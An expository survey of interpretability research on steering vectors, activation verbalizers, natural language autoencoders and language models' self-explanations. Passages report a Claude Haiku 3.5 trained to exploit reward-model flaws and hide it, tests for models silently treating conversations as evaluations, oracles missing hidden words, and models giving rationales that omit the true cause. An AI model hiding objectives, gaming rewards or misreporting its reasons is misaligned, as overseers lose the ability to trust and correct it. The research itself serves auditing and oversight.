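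In Llama, the translation vector scored 0.824 and none of the comparison vectors scored above 0.085. In Qwen, the past-tense vector scored 0.544, while the three non-random comparison vectors scored between 0.612 and 0.665. The random vector scored 0.175, so a researcher who used only random controls would have concluded that the Qwen vector was specific to its task.

Two of the three vectors that beat it came from the same task, so only the third vector's success counts against a link with the past tense. The third was for a different task, which makes it an unrelated-target baseline like the "flute" map of a husky.

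Even Llama's selective vector did not recreate what the model normally does. The function vectors were 26 times as long as the typical difference between activations for the scrambled and correct prompts in Llama, and 77 times as long in Qwen. When scaled down to the size of that difference, they had almost no effect. Copying the correct prompt's activation at the chosen layer alone also had almost no effect. The intervention controls the output by creating activations unlike those the model would normally produce, as did the swaps through dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described.

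By contrast, Shih and colleagues trained models to track a changing state through a list of moves, then edited the internal value of one state. Qwen applied the next move to the edited value 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% after equivalent random edits. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match. A push towards one fixed answer could not produce this result, so it is much better evidence that an edit has changed a value the model uses. The function vectors were tested on only one task and one layer per model, both chosen because steering worked well there.

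### Many vectors with the same effect

A vector can be selective without being the only one that works. Luo and colleagues had the measured effects of all 960 null vectors, so they could check how the effect changed with similarity to the real vector. Some of the groups they formed were:

| Average cosine with the real vector | Effect, as a share of the real vector's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
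| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

A vector with a cosine of 0.30 to the real one is about 73 degrees away from it, yet vectors like this had nearly three quarters of the real vector's effect. The table therefore shows that a large effect cannot identify one direction as the right one. It does not prove that similarity causes the effect, because the groups mix the three null families, which also differ in other ways.

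As many as 1/0.154², or about 42, mutually perpendicular vectors could each be as well aligned with the gradient of the score as the real vector, whose cosine with it was 0.154. This is because the squared cosines of perpendicular vectors with any given direction add up to at most 1. If these vectors also disturbed the model's other predictions equally, small pushes along any of them would have about the same effect on the score.

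Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a more general argument. For small pushes, the model's output logits are approximately

o ≈ o₀ + αJv,

where o₀ is the unsteered output, α is the strength and the matrix J describes how the logits respond to changes in the activation. Suppose J ignores some direction v₀, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv, and v and v + v₀ steer the model identically. Any multiple of v₀ would do as well, so there are infinitely many equivalent vectors.

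The argument requires a direction that has no effect at all on the model's output, whatever the prompt. A real model may have no such direction, since J has tens of thousands of rows, one for each possible token, and changes from prompt to prompt. It is more realistic to claim that many directions have very little effect.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this with vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness, in a Llama and a Qwen model. Adding a random perpendicular vector changed the trait scores by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. But for formality in Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector of equal length moved the logits by a distance of 41, compared with 44 for steering itself. The trait classifiers evidently missed most of that change.

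They also built vectors in two ways, by taking the mean difference and by finding the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosines between the two versions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the resulting trait scores differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. The lowest cosine is puzzling, because vectors that point partly in opposite directions should have partly opposite effects. Perhaps the effects were equivalent, or too weak for the classifier to tell apart. A positive control, using a vector known to have a different effect on the trait, would help settle this.

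Venkatesh and Kurapath found that their steering vectors reliably changed behaviour in the intended direction. They object to the further claim that a particular vector represents honesty or formality inside the model, because behaviour alone cannot single that vector out.

### What else a vector changes

A steering vector is named after the effect its maker wanted, but it may have other effects too. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four models to trust a supplied passage when it contradicted what they had learned in training. For example, a model asked who won the 1994 NCAA basketball championship might remember the Arkansas Razorbacks but see a passage that names the Duke Blue Devils. The steered model should then answer "Duke".

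All five methods of building the steering directions, including mean difference, raised the share of answers that followed the passage by 8 to 27 percentage points on all four models. In most cases, accuracy without a passage hardly changed. By these two measures, the vectors had the effect they were named for.

Goyal and Daumé then supplied passages that were on a related topic but did not answer the question, such as one about the Kentucky Wildcats winning in 1996. The right response was to ignore the passage and answer from memory. Accuracy fell by 10 to 25 points in every combination of model and method. Qwen-7B's accuracy fell from 25% to 4% with a mean-difference vector. The vectors seem to have made the models more likely to use whatever the passage contained, relevant or not. General damage to the models is an unlikely explanation, because the same models could still answer without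 a passage.

This happened even though Goyal and Daumé had included examples without a passage when building the vectors, to protect the models' ability to answer from memory. A random-direction control would not have exposed the problem either. The effect may well have been specific to those directions, but the name "faithfulness to the passage" described it too favorably.

To limit side effects, Raj chose only steering strengths that kept losses on three standard benchmarks within 3 percentage points. Accuracy on a separate set of 64 maths problems still fell by about 10 points on average, although the drop was statistically significant in only 14 of 56 cases.

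Reversing Raj's hallucination vectors also failed to reverse their effect in free-form writing. A language model rated the answers for hallucination on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was 1.86 without steering, and it rose to about 2.08 whether the model was steered towards hallucination or away from it. The ratings covered only 24 prompts, and Raj did not check them against human judgements. But because the effect was the same in both directions, it looks more like a general disturbance than control over hallucination.

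## Models that describe another model's activations in words

A verbalizer is a language model that takes the activations of another model, the subject model, as input and describes them in words. Unlike a probe, a verbalizer can respond to any question, or write a description without being asked one. But it has also learned as many facts as any other language model of its size, so it can produce a sensible answer from memory without using the activations.

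### Activation oracles

Activation oracles are verbalizers that answer questions. To ask one whether a subject model was reading a favourable film review:

1. Run the subject model on the review and record its activations v_1, …, v_K at one layer, for example layer 18.
2. Write the prompt "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", with one question mark for each activation.
3. Run the oracle on this prompt. At an early layer, rescale each v_i to the length of the oracle's own activation h_i at the matching question mark, and add it. The result is h_i + ‖h_i‖ · v_i / ‖v_i‖.
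4. Read the oracle's answer.

The oracle starts as a copy of the subject model, and researchers then train it on about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about the instructions the subject model received, and others are yes-no questions about a text. Most ask for the words just before or after the ones the activations came from, because any text can supply such examples without human labelling. The developers did not train the oracle to express uncertainty, and *Activation Oracles* reports that it often answers even when its confidence is low. Confidence scores could reduce this problem.

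The best evidence for oracles comes from tests in which the secret appears nowhere in the text. One test used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B-IT, each trained to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle's training included activations only from the original model, yet it named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best rival interpretability method. In another test, where Llama 3.3 70B was following a concealed instruction, the oracle's lead was smaller, at 59% to 52%. The developers wrote two questions for each test and reported results for the one that did better on separate validation prompts.

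### Natural language autoencoders

An activation oracle needs training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method developed at Anthropic that learns without them. It trains two models together:

1. The verbalizer, a copy of the subject model, receives an activation h in place of one token and writes an explanation z, usually a few short paragraphs.
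2. The reconstructor, built from the subject model's lower layers, reads only z and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation.
3. Training reduces the error ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that let the reconstructor get closer to h.

The autoencoders in the study reproduced 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

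The training objective does not require the explanation to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the verbalizer's text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The team therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They gave Opus the original text but no activations, and asked it to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. So the explanations got their initial style, and perhaps some of their content, from Opus's guesses.

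The verbalizer could also have hidden a code in its wording. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### What auditors have found with autoencoders

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, it replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The explanations referred to Russian even at points before the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the team changed the drink to champagne. The team suspected faulty training data and found foreign prompts that had been translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language.

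The team also edited explanations to see whether the model's behaviour would change. While Opus was writing a rhyming couplet, the explanation of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. The team replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the two reconstructed activations as a steering vector. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, although steering succeeded only about half the time.

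In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus was treating a conversation as a test without saying so. Nobody can observe this directly, so they used ordinary coding sessions as a negative control. The method flagged 2 of 50, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 real evaluations, including 7 in which the model never mentioned being tested. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic tended to lower these rates. The method did worse on a blackmail scenario, where it flagged fewer transcripts than simply reading the model's text did.

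Their most demanding test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. It had been trained on data that included invented documents about flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and had learned to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so. Auditing agents with an autoencoder could find the root cause of this behavior without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. When the agents could search just the part of the data that contained the invented documents, search alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

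The verbalizer in this test began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had also learned from the invented documents and might have mentioned reward models from its own memory. Two details suggest that the activations mattered. The mentions were most common at one particular token, and an autoencoder trained on a later layer named individual biases but not the reward-model concept behind them. An auditor would have found the answer useful either way, but it is evidence of what the model represented at that moment only if it came from the activation.

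### A baseline that sees only the text

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether verbalizers need activations to do well on the usual benchmarks. The subject model read a text that mentioned a country, such as the United States, and the verbalizer had to name that country's currency. One verbalizer was trained much like an activation oracle, but on a narrower set of questions. The other, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into the prompt of a model that hasn't been trained to read activations.

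The control was an ordinary copy of the same language model, given the text and the question but no activations. On Llama 3, this control and the trained verbalizer both had an average accuracy of 0.64, while Patchscopes scored 0.38. On Ministral, the control scored 0.68 and the trained verbalizer scored 0.61.

The trained verbalizer never saw the text, so it could only have learned which country the question was about from the activations. But it could have succeeded by text inversion, working out what the text said and then recalling the currency itself. An explanation produced this way tells the user about the subject model's input, which the user already has.

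Li and colleagues showed that text inversion was feasible by training a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. They then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama 3. Llama 3's accuracy on the six kinds of question again averaged about 0.64 when the text was reconstructed from the activations of every token at one layer. Reconstruction from a single activation was less faithful, and accuracy was lower.

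### When the two models have learned different facts

A better test uses facts that only one of the models has learned. Li and colleagues invented people, gave each a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained models on their biographies. The table shows the trained verbalizer's accuracy when both the people and their attributes were fictional.

| Which model had learned the facts | Accuracy across the six attributes | What a faithful verbalizer should do |
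|---|---|---|
| Subject model only | 0 | Report the facts |
| Both models | 0.15 to 0.33 | Report the facts |
| Verbalizer only | 0.12 to 0.45 | Report none of them |

The last row is the negative control. The subject model had never learned anything about these people, but the verbalizer still supplied their attributes. It evidently extracted a name from the activations and supplied the attributes from its own training.

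The first row is harder to interpret because, although the subject model had learned the facts, its activations may not have held them in a form that is easy to read. Even in the second setting, a linear probe trained on the subject model's activations scored only 0.18 to 0.38. Each attribute in that setting had at most ten possible values, so guesses would have been right fairly often.

Stereotypes can also produce false successes. In one version of the test, the people's attributes matched what their names suggested, and the trained verbalizer got 72% of the countries right. After Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the people, it got 3% right.

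*Activation Oracles* responds with its own version of the shuffled test. An untrained model got about 5% of the answers right, while the oracles for open models got about 14% and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. The paper also notes that the subject models' knowledge was brittle. They answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly, but were close to chance when yes-no questions tested the same facts. More varied training therefore seems to help an oracle read facts that it has not learned itself, though the oracles for open models still miss most of them.

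Tests with secret words give better evidence against text inversion, but a clue in the subject model's text can weaken that evidence. If the model writes that its secret grows on trees and falls in autumn, an oracle could reconstruct the clue and guess the word. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* included a condition in which the subject model wrote controlled, uninformative text. An ordinary oracle named the word 93% of the time when the model gave hints, and still did well on the uninformative text, at least for models trained to cooperate with the user.

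### The same words with different states behind them

Text inversion cannot help the oracle if the nearby words are identical in both conditions. The MATS team therefore took 54 short snippets of reasoning from their puzzles with missing facts, such as "No, because it's a", that could appear whether or not the puzzle was complete. The oracle received activations from the same words in both conditions, so only the subject model's internal state could differ. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified the missing fact.

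This counts against the oracle only if the activations over a few neutral words record that a fact is missing. A probe that could tell the two conditions apart from those activations would have shown that they do.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes two other tasks on which text inversion could not help, and the oracle performed at or near chance on both. On the arithmetic test, it gave the same few numbers for every problem. The other task was to detect when the subject model had changed its answer to suit the user's preference without mentioning the user in its reasoning. Given activations from the whole reply, the oracle distinguished these cases from ordinary ones with an AUROC of only 0.60, on 20 prompts.

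Besides detecting weak steering, as described earlier, the oracle beat a text-only baseline on two tasks:

- When the subject model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the oracle chose the right kind of reason from four options 66% of the time. A language model that saw only the same few words got 47%. With just 15 questions, the difference is about three answers.
- The oracle recovered the preceding words with an F1 score of about 45%, compared with 19.5% for the language model. For the following words, the scores were about 38% and 30%.

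The second result comes from a task much like the oracle's training, and text inversion consists of reconstructing nearby words. The oracle could sometimes explain in its own words why the model was about to change course. But when the team edited the earlier reasoning to create a different mistake, the oracle's correct answers mostly repeated keywords from near the activations.

### Useful explanations with mostly false claims

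Autoencoder explanations often contain details that the user can check against the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract and judge these claims, and found a substantial rate of confabulation. For example, an explanation for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage had not mentioned.

Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred in the explanations for neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim from an explanation made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did. The rate of confabulation stayed roughly flat during training, even though this difference suggested that training should reduce it.

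Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the accuracy of an explanation's claims separately from its usefulness. They tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model that saw only the explanations answered classification questions about the original texts, such as their topic or tense, with 79% to 86% accuracy. It picked each text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. A second judge compared the explanations with the texts and found that 76% to 93% of the explanations' claims were unsupported or contradicted.

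One example shows how both results can hold. The text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave three wrong names (Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell), but a reader could still tell from it that the text was about somebody's real name. The wrong names may even have helped the reconstructor, since most of them have similar endings to the right one. The training rewards any wording that helps reconstruct the activation, whether or not it is true.

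A claim counts as "unsupported" here if the text doesn't support it, even if it is true of the model. If Opus had planned to use "rabbit" but not yet written it, a correct report of that plan could also have counted as unsupported. Such a plan would not explain wrong names for a performer. Lek and colleagues used automated judges throughout, so the exact percentages may depend on the judge.

### Swapping in another text's explanation

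High classification accuracy could come from vague explanations that fit many texts. Lek and colleagues tested for this with pairs of closely related texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They asked a judge who had lent the book, giving it either the matching explanation or the explanation for the other text. The score is

separation = log [p(right answer | matched explanation) / p(right answer | mismatched explanation)].

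An explanation that mentions only the loan of a book scores zero, because it is equally helpful for both texts. A positive score means the explanation contains information about this particular activation.

At the start of reinforcement learning, the average separation was between 0.6 and 1.1, depending on the model. Within a few hundred updates, it rose to between 1.2 and 2.4. The ratio inside the logarithm therefore rose from about 2 or 3 to between 3 and 11. This means the explanations became more specific and depended on the activations.

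The separation is how much the right explanation helps plus how much the wrong one hurts, each compared with no explanation. The score could rise just because the wrong explanations became more misleading, so Lek and colleagues also report the two parts separately. The test does not rule out text inversion, because an accurate reconstruction of each sentence would get an excellent score.

When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders on three open models with the standard recipe, better reconstruction went together with more false claims and worse writing. This differs from the flat rate that Anthropic reported, though the models and judges were different too. They trace part of the problem to the reward. All activations have length 1 in this setup, so if μ is the average of the activations compatible with an explanation, the lowest possible expected error is

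2 − 2‖μ‖.

The error depends only on the average of the activations that fit the explanation. Suppose an activation may point up, down, left or right with equal probability. The correct explanation "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but left and right still average to zero, so the error stays at 2.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", the word "horizontal" now helps. On the three models, this lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78–84% to 61–73%, with similar classification accuracy. Most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, and the new reward does not check them against the text either.

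### Reporting a bird that is not there

An oracle can also report a concept that has no visible effect on the subject model. In one test, however, the effect matched the report. A researcher used gradient descent to find a vector that made an oracle for Gemma-2-9B-IT answer "bird" when asked which group of animals the model was thinking about. When steered with this vector and asked for five animals, the model listed a sparrow, a robin, a blue jay, a cardinal and a wren.

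The researcher then repeated the search with a penalty for changing the model's final activations on neutral prompts. The oracle's answer was still "bird", but the steered model listed a dog, a cat, an elephant, a giraffe and a lion. Even at more than three times the steering strength, when the text began to break down, it mentioned no birds.

This worked reliably only for birds, and the researcher tried that case just three times. The second vector might represent birds in a form that later layers do not use, or it might exploit a quirk of the oracle, as adversarial examples do with image classifiers. A vector built to fool an oracle is weak evidence of how often the oracle is wrong on ordinary activations. But the result does show that the oracle's report can disagree with the model's behaviour, so the report alone is not enough to establish that a concept is affecting the output.

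### Missing a word that is there

Trying to improve an oracle can cause the opposite error. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes versions of Qwen3-8B that each hid one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". The researchers trained a new oracle on the activations of each version. The oracle trained on the model that hid "leaf", for example, became worse at finding that word.

| Model that supplied the oracle's training activations | Hidden word named exactly |
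|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

These figures come from the condition with the clearest effect. For models trained to refuse requests for the word, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller.

The blind spot was specific to the word. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the leaf oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while the moon oracle did the reverse. A probe on the oracle's activations could identify the hidden word far more often than chance, so the information had reached the oracle. Removing the oracle's extra training from layers 18 to 23 partly restored its ability to name the word. Perhaps the oracle learned to leave the word out because it was in the background of every training example but was never the answer.

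An auditor who trained an oracle specifically for a suspicious model could therefore wrongly clear it. The oracle's confidence might not reveal the mistake, because these oracles often gave a high probability to some other word.

### Do the tools improve predictions?

One reason to explain a model's behaviour is to predict what would change it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated system called CHIVE to test explanations in this way:

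1. Sample 30 replies from a model for each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real users.
2. Have a language model flag replies that show an unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an agent edit the prompt in different ways, sample new replies, and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Have a judge check how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

For example, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for the output of a short function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 replies. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

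Each test item describes an edit and claims that it changes the behaviour. True claims come from edits that changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and false ones from edits that changed it by no more than 15. The false claims are plausible because the agent had picked those edits as worth trying. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the probability that each claim was true. It was given only the conversation in the baseline, but in other versions it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

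None of the tools helped. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, they changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and settings, and every confidence interval included zero. Results were similar when the team tested a second subject model, when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and after an automated overnight search for better prompts. All four team members had helped develop activation oracles, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

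Opus made some use of the tools. For the code example, the autoencoder's description of a random number between "min" and "max" helped Opus see that the names were misleading. In other cases, the output misled Opus or left out what mattered. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but both were already visible in the conversation. An explicit statement that one caused the other appeared for only 0.6% of the claims whose edits had changed the behaviour.

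This also helps explain the better results on secret words and hidden objectives. Further training can plant a concept that stands out because it appears nowhere in the prompt. In ordinary conversations, the cause is often part of the prompt, and the user needs to know which part.

Developers often recommend verbalizers for generating hypotheses rather than for deciding between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour, including the unexpected replies in Russian. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses. In every case, both models included the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. But the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, and the original auditors still had to decide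 which guess to pursue.

The benchmark does not let tools intervene on the model, because an intervention could come close to running the experiment that Opus has to predict. Its behaviours are also simpler than many that safety auditors study. Karvonen and colleagues still see value in these tools for detecting internal states, but recommend treating any causal claim based on them as only suggestive. For example, being told that a model "viewed" a security bypass as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it thought otherwise.

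### When the model explains itself well, badly or not at all

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem with other interpretability tools. A tool may seem useful only because the researcher could have got the answer by asking the model. To control for this, they trained 720 small models to use hidden rules to make yes-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given its price, colour and eight other details. Some models gave their true reasons, some gave false reasons based on unrelated details, and the rest had no training in giving reasons.

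An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. The table shows the agent's accuracy, in per cent, with different kinds of extra information.

| Extra information | No explanation training | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
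| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the stated reasons were true, reading them worked better than any tool. Otherwise, relevance patching worked best. It uses a modified gradient to score how much each detail contributed to the decision. Sparse autoencoder features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the gradient scores largely reflected whether a detail affected the decision, while the other tools' scores mostly did not.

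They also proved a limit on what any tool can add. Let D be the ten decisions, V the model's stated reasons, X a new case, Y the model's decision on it and W the tool's output. For the best possible predictor, adding W raises accuracy by at most

√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I, the conditional mutual information, is what W reveals about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. If the tool reveals nothing new, the limit is zero. A real agent might still benefit from a tool that points out something it had missed in the examples.

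How well the baseline uses the examples therefore also matters. A simple program took a vote among decision trees consistent with the ten examples, without access to the models' internals. It scored 77.1% on the models with no explanation training and 78.5% on those that gave false reasons. It achieved nearly half of relevance patching's gain over the plain baseline on the first group and almost all of it on the second, though it had the advantage of correctly assuming that each rule was a decision tree.

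## Language models asked to justify an answer or report an inner state

Most people who want to know why a language model gave an answer ask the model itself. It produced the answer, so its explanation could in principle draw on whatever led to it. But the model has also learned from a vast number of human explanations, and it can write a sensible one for almost any answer, including answers it would never have given.

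### Two kinds of "why"

Asking a model to explain an answer can mean asking for a justification or for a cause. A justification is a good argument that the answer is right, and a model can legitimately give one for an answer that somebody else chose. An explanation of the cause is true only if the thing it mentions influenced the answer. If a model picks option B because the last three answers were B, then cites a theorem that proves B, it has given a sound justification but misreported the cause.

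A forced-answer test checks whether an explanation depends on the model's having chosen the answer:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask why it gave that answer.
3. In a second copy of the conversation, replace the answer with one the model did not choose, and again ask why it gave that answer.
4. Show both rationales to a judge who does not know what the model chose, and ask which one goes with the real choice.

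Asking a model for reasons before it answers can change the answer, so the answer has to come first. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), three models answered survey questions about housing. When they had to explain first, 20.6% to 35.3% of their answers differed from those they gave without explaining. Some of this difference is random variation, since every run was a fresh sample.

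Suppose the judge picks the right rationale on 110 of 200 questions, or 55%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time, so the judge may have seen no difference between the rationales. Even if the judge's true accuracy is 55%, the odds that any one pick is right are only about 1.2 to 1. With 150 right out of 200, the odds would be 3 to 1, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the result.

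The higher score still needs a baseline, because the judge might succeed just by picking the better argument. Models tend to choose the better answer, and better answers are easier to argue for. To test for this, a second model can argue for both answers without choosing either. If the judge picks the argument for the first model's choice in 140 of those 200 pairs, only about 10 of the original 150 successes suggest that the first model's rationale depended on its choice.

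If the score were near 50%, a reader could not tell from a rationale whether it gives the model's real reason, because the model writes an equally good one for an answer it did not choose. The real rationales could still be true, since the model may have chosen B for the same reason anyone would give for B.

### Choice blindness in people

Psychologists developed a version of this test for people. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some rounds, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In 3 of the 15 rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

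People noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 swapped rounds, or 13%. Counting swaps they mentioned only in the interview afterwards raises the figure to at most 26%. In the other rounds, they explained a choice they had not made, an effect that Johansson and colleagues named choice blindness. Some of their reasons fit only the face they were holding, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others fit only their original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn.

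Three raters scored the explanations without knowing which ones followed a swap. They found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. People questioned their own choice more often after a swap, but did so in only 5% of those explanations. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and Sikström (2006) compared word frequencies and meanings by computer and also found very few differences between the two sets.

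Detection rates depend on the task. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) swapped jams and teas, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, the detection rate was 34% for neutral faces and 18% for sad ones. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, the experimenters altered people's ratings, and the detection rate was 40.5%.

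People may also notice more swaps than they admit. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise, as they looked at swapped pictures. Their pupils widened after swaps whether or not they reported anything. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people often detect a swap but hesitate to mention it, and they doubt that choice blindness is as general as earlier studies suggested. If this is right, some people in those studies knowingly gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

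### Models that learn they "chose" the other reply

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the swap on both people and language models. The 50 human annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies, a kind of judgement that developers use to train models, and detected 9% of 200 swaps. Their explanations for undetected swaps were about as long as their genuine ones and took about as long to write.

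Fifteen language models judged 200 pairs of replies. After each judgement, Wu calmly told the model that it had preferred the reply it had actually rejected, and asked what made that reply stronger. DeepSeek-V3 had called one reply "unhelpful and repetitive", but after being told it had preferred that reply, it praised it for directly addressing the user's request.

Most models did much better than the people. Nine of the fifteen accepted the false attribution at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. But each model could detect the swap by rereading its original judgement and reasons, which were still in the conversation. When the original judgement was only a label, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also accepted significantly more swaps, while six still caught nearly all of them.

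So an objection from a model may show only that it can read its own transcript. A model that can recall its choice may still abandon it. In another condition, Wu stated the model's choice correctly but added that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. The 13 models with usable data for this condition gave in at a median rate of 91.4%.

Wu measured how often models accepted a swap but did not test whether a judge could tell the resulting rationales from real ones. Several of the models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the acceptance rates may not apply to current models.

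### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because this reasoning comes first, it can influence the answer, unlike a later explanation, but it can still omit the factors that affected it most.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues biased models' answers and checked whether the models mentioned this in their explanations. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right option was always A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong. In their explanations, the models argued for A on the merits and almost never mentioned the pattern.

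Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, ran similar tests on newer models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which reason at length in a separate section before their visible reply. The planted cues included a remark that most people had chosen a particular option. Yang and colleagues looked for three kinds of failure:

- Self-disagreement, where the reasoning reaches one answer and then states another.
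- Post-hoc rationalization, where the reasoning admits to a guess but the visible reply presents the answer as well founded.
- Withholding, where a cue changes the answer but the explanation does not mention it.

In one case, the model noted in its reasoning that its result was not among the options and attributed this to a typo or a miscalculation. Its visible reply then presented option A as correct "based on the provided information". Failures of these kinds appeared in every model and became more common when the researchers had the models skip or shorten the reasoning section, which developers sometimes do to save computation.

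Comparing a model's reasoning with its reply can expose a rationalization, but only if the reasoning states that the answer was a guess. Planting a cue works without such a statement, because the tester can measure the cue's effect by removing it.

### How convincing a rationale for a wrong answer can be

In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) measured how well rationales for wrong answers persuade another model. The test used 300 multiple-choice questions that Qwen3.5-27B had answered correctly in all seven screening runs. For each question, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the most persuasive argument it could for the wrong option that Qwen found most tempting.

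Without any advice, Qwen got about 1% of these questions wrong. A short note naming the wrong option, placed just after the options, raised the error rate to 21.7%. Adding Opus's argument to the note raised it to 40.4%, and moving both before the question raised it to 67.2%. Opus wrote these arguments on request, so their quality is not evidence of which answer Opus would have chosen.

A model's rationale can also make its errors harder to correct. Qwen corrected 80% of its wrong answers when given a note that only named the right option, but 23% when the conversation also contained its original reasoning and answer. The study covers one model and one set of questions, and models differ widely in how readily they follow advice.

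### Explaining a mistake after the truth is known

A model can also explain an error fluently once someone has pointed it out. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short exam answers about happiness and asked them to match the answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal, and the weaker models usually attributed it to an adult. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the correct matches and asked what had led the model to its original choices.

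DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical. Its explanations used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114 sessions, and 108 of them began by thanking the user. When the models saw the texts without background information, DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy of the six, at 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing, and the highest average confidence, at 88%. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time and used some form of "stereotype" in 18 of 96 sessions. Lee concludes that the quality of a model's self-diagnosis does not indicate the quality of its judgement.

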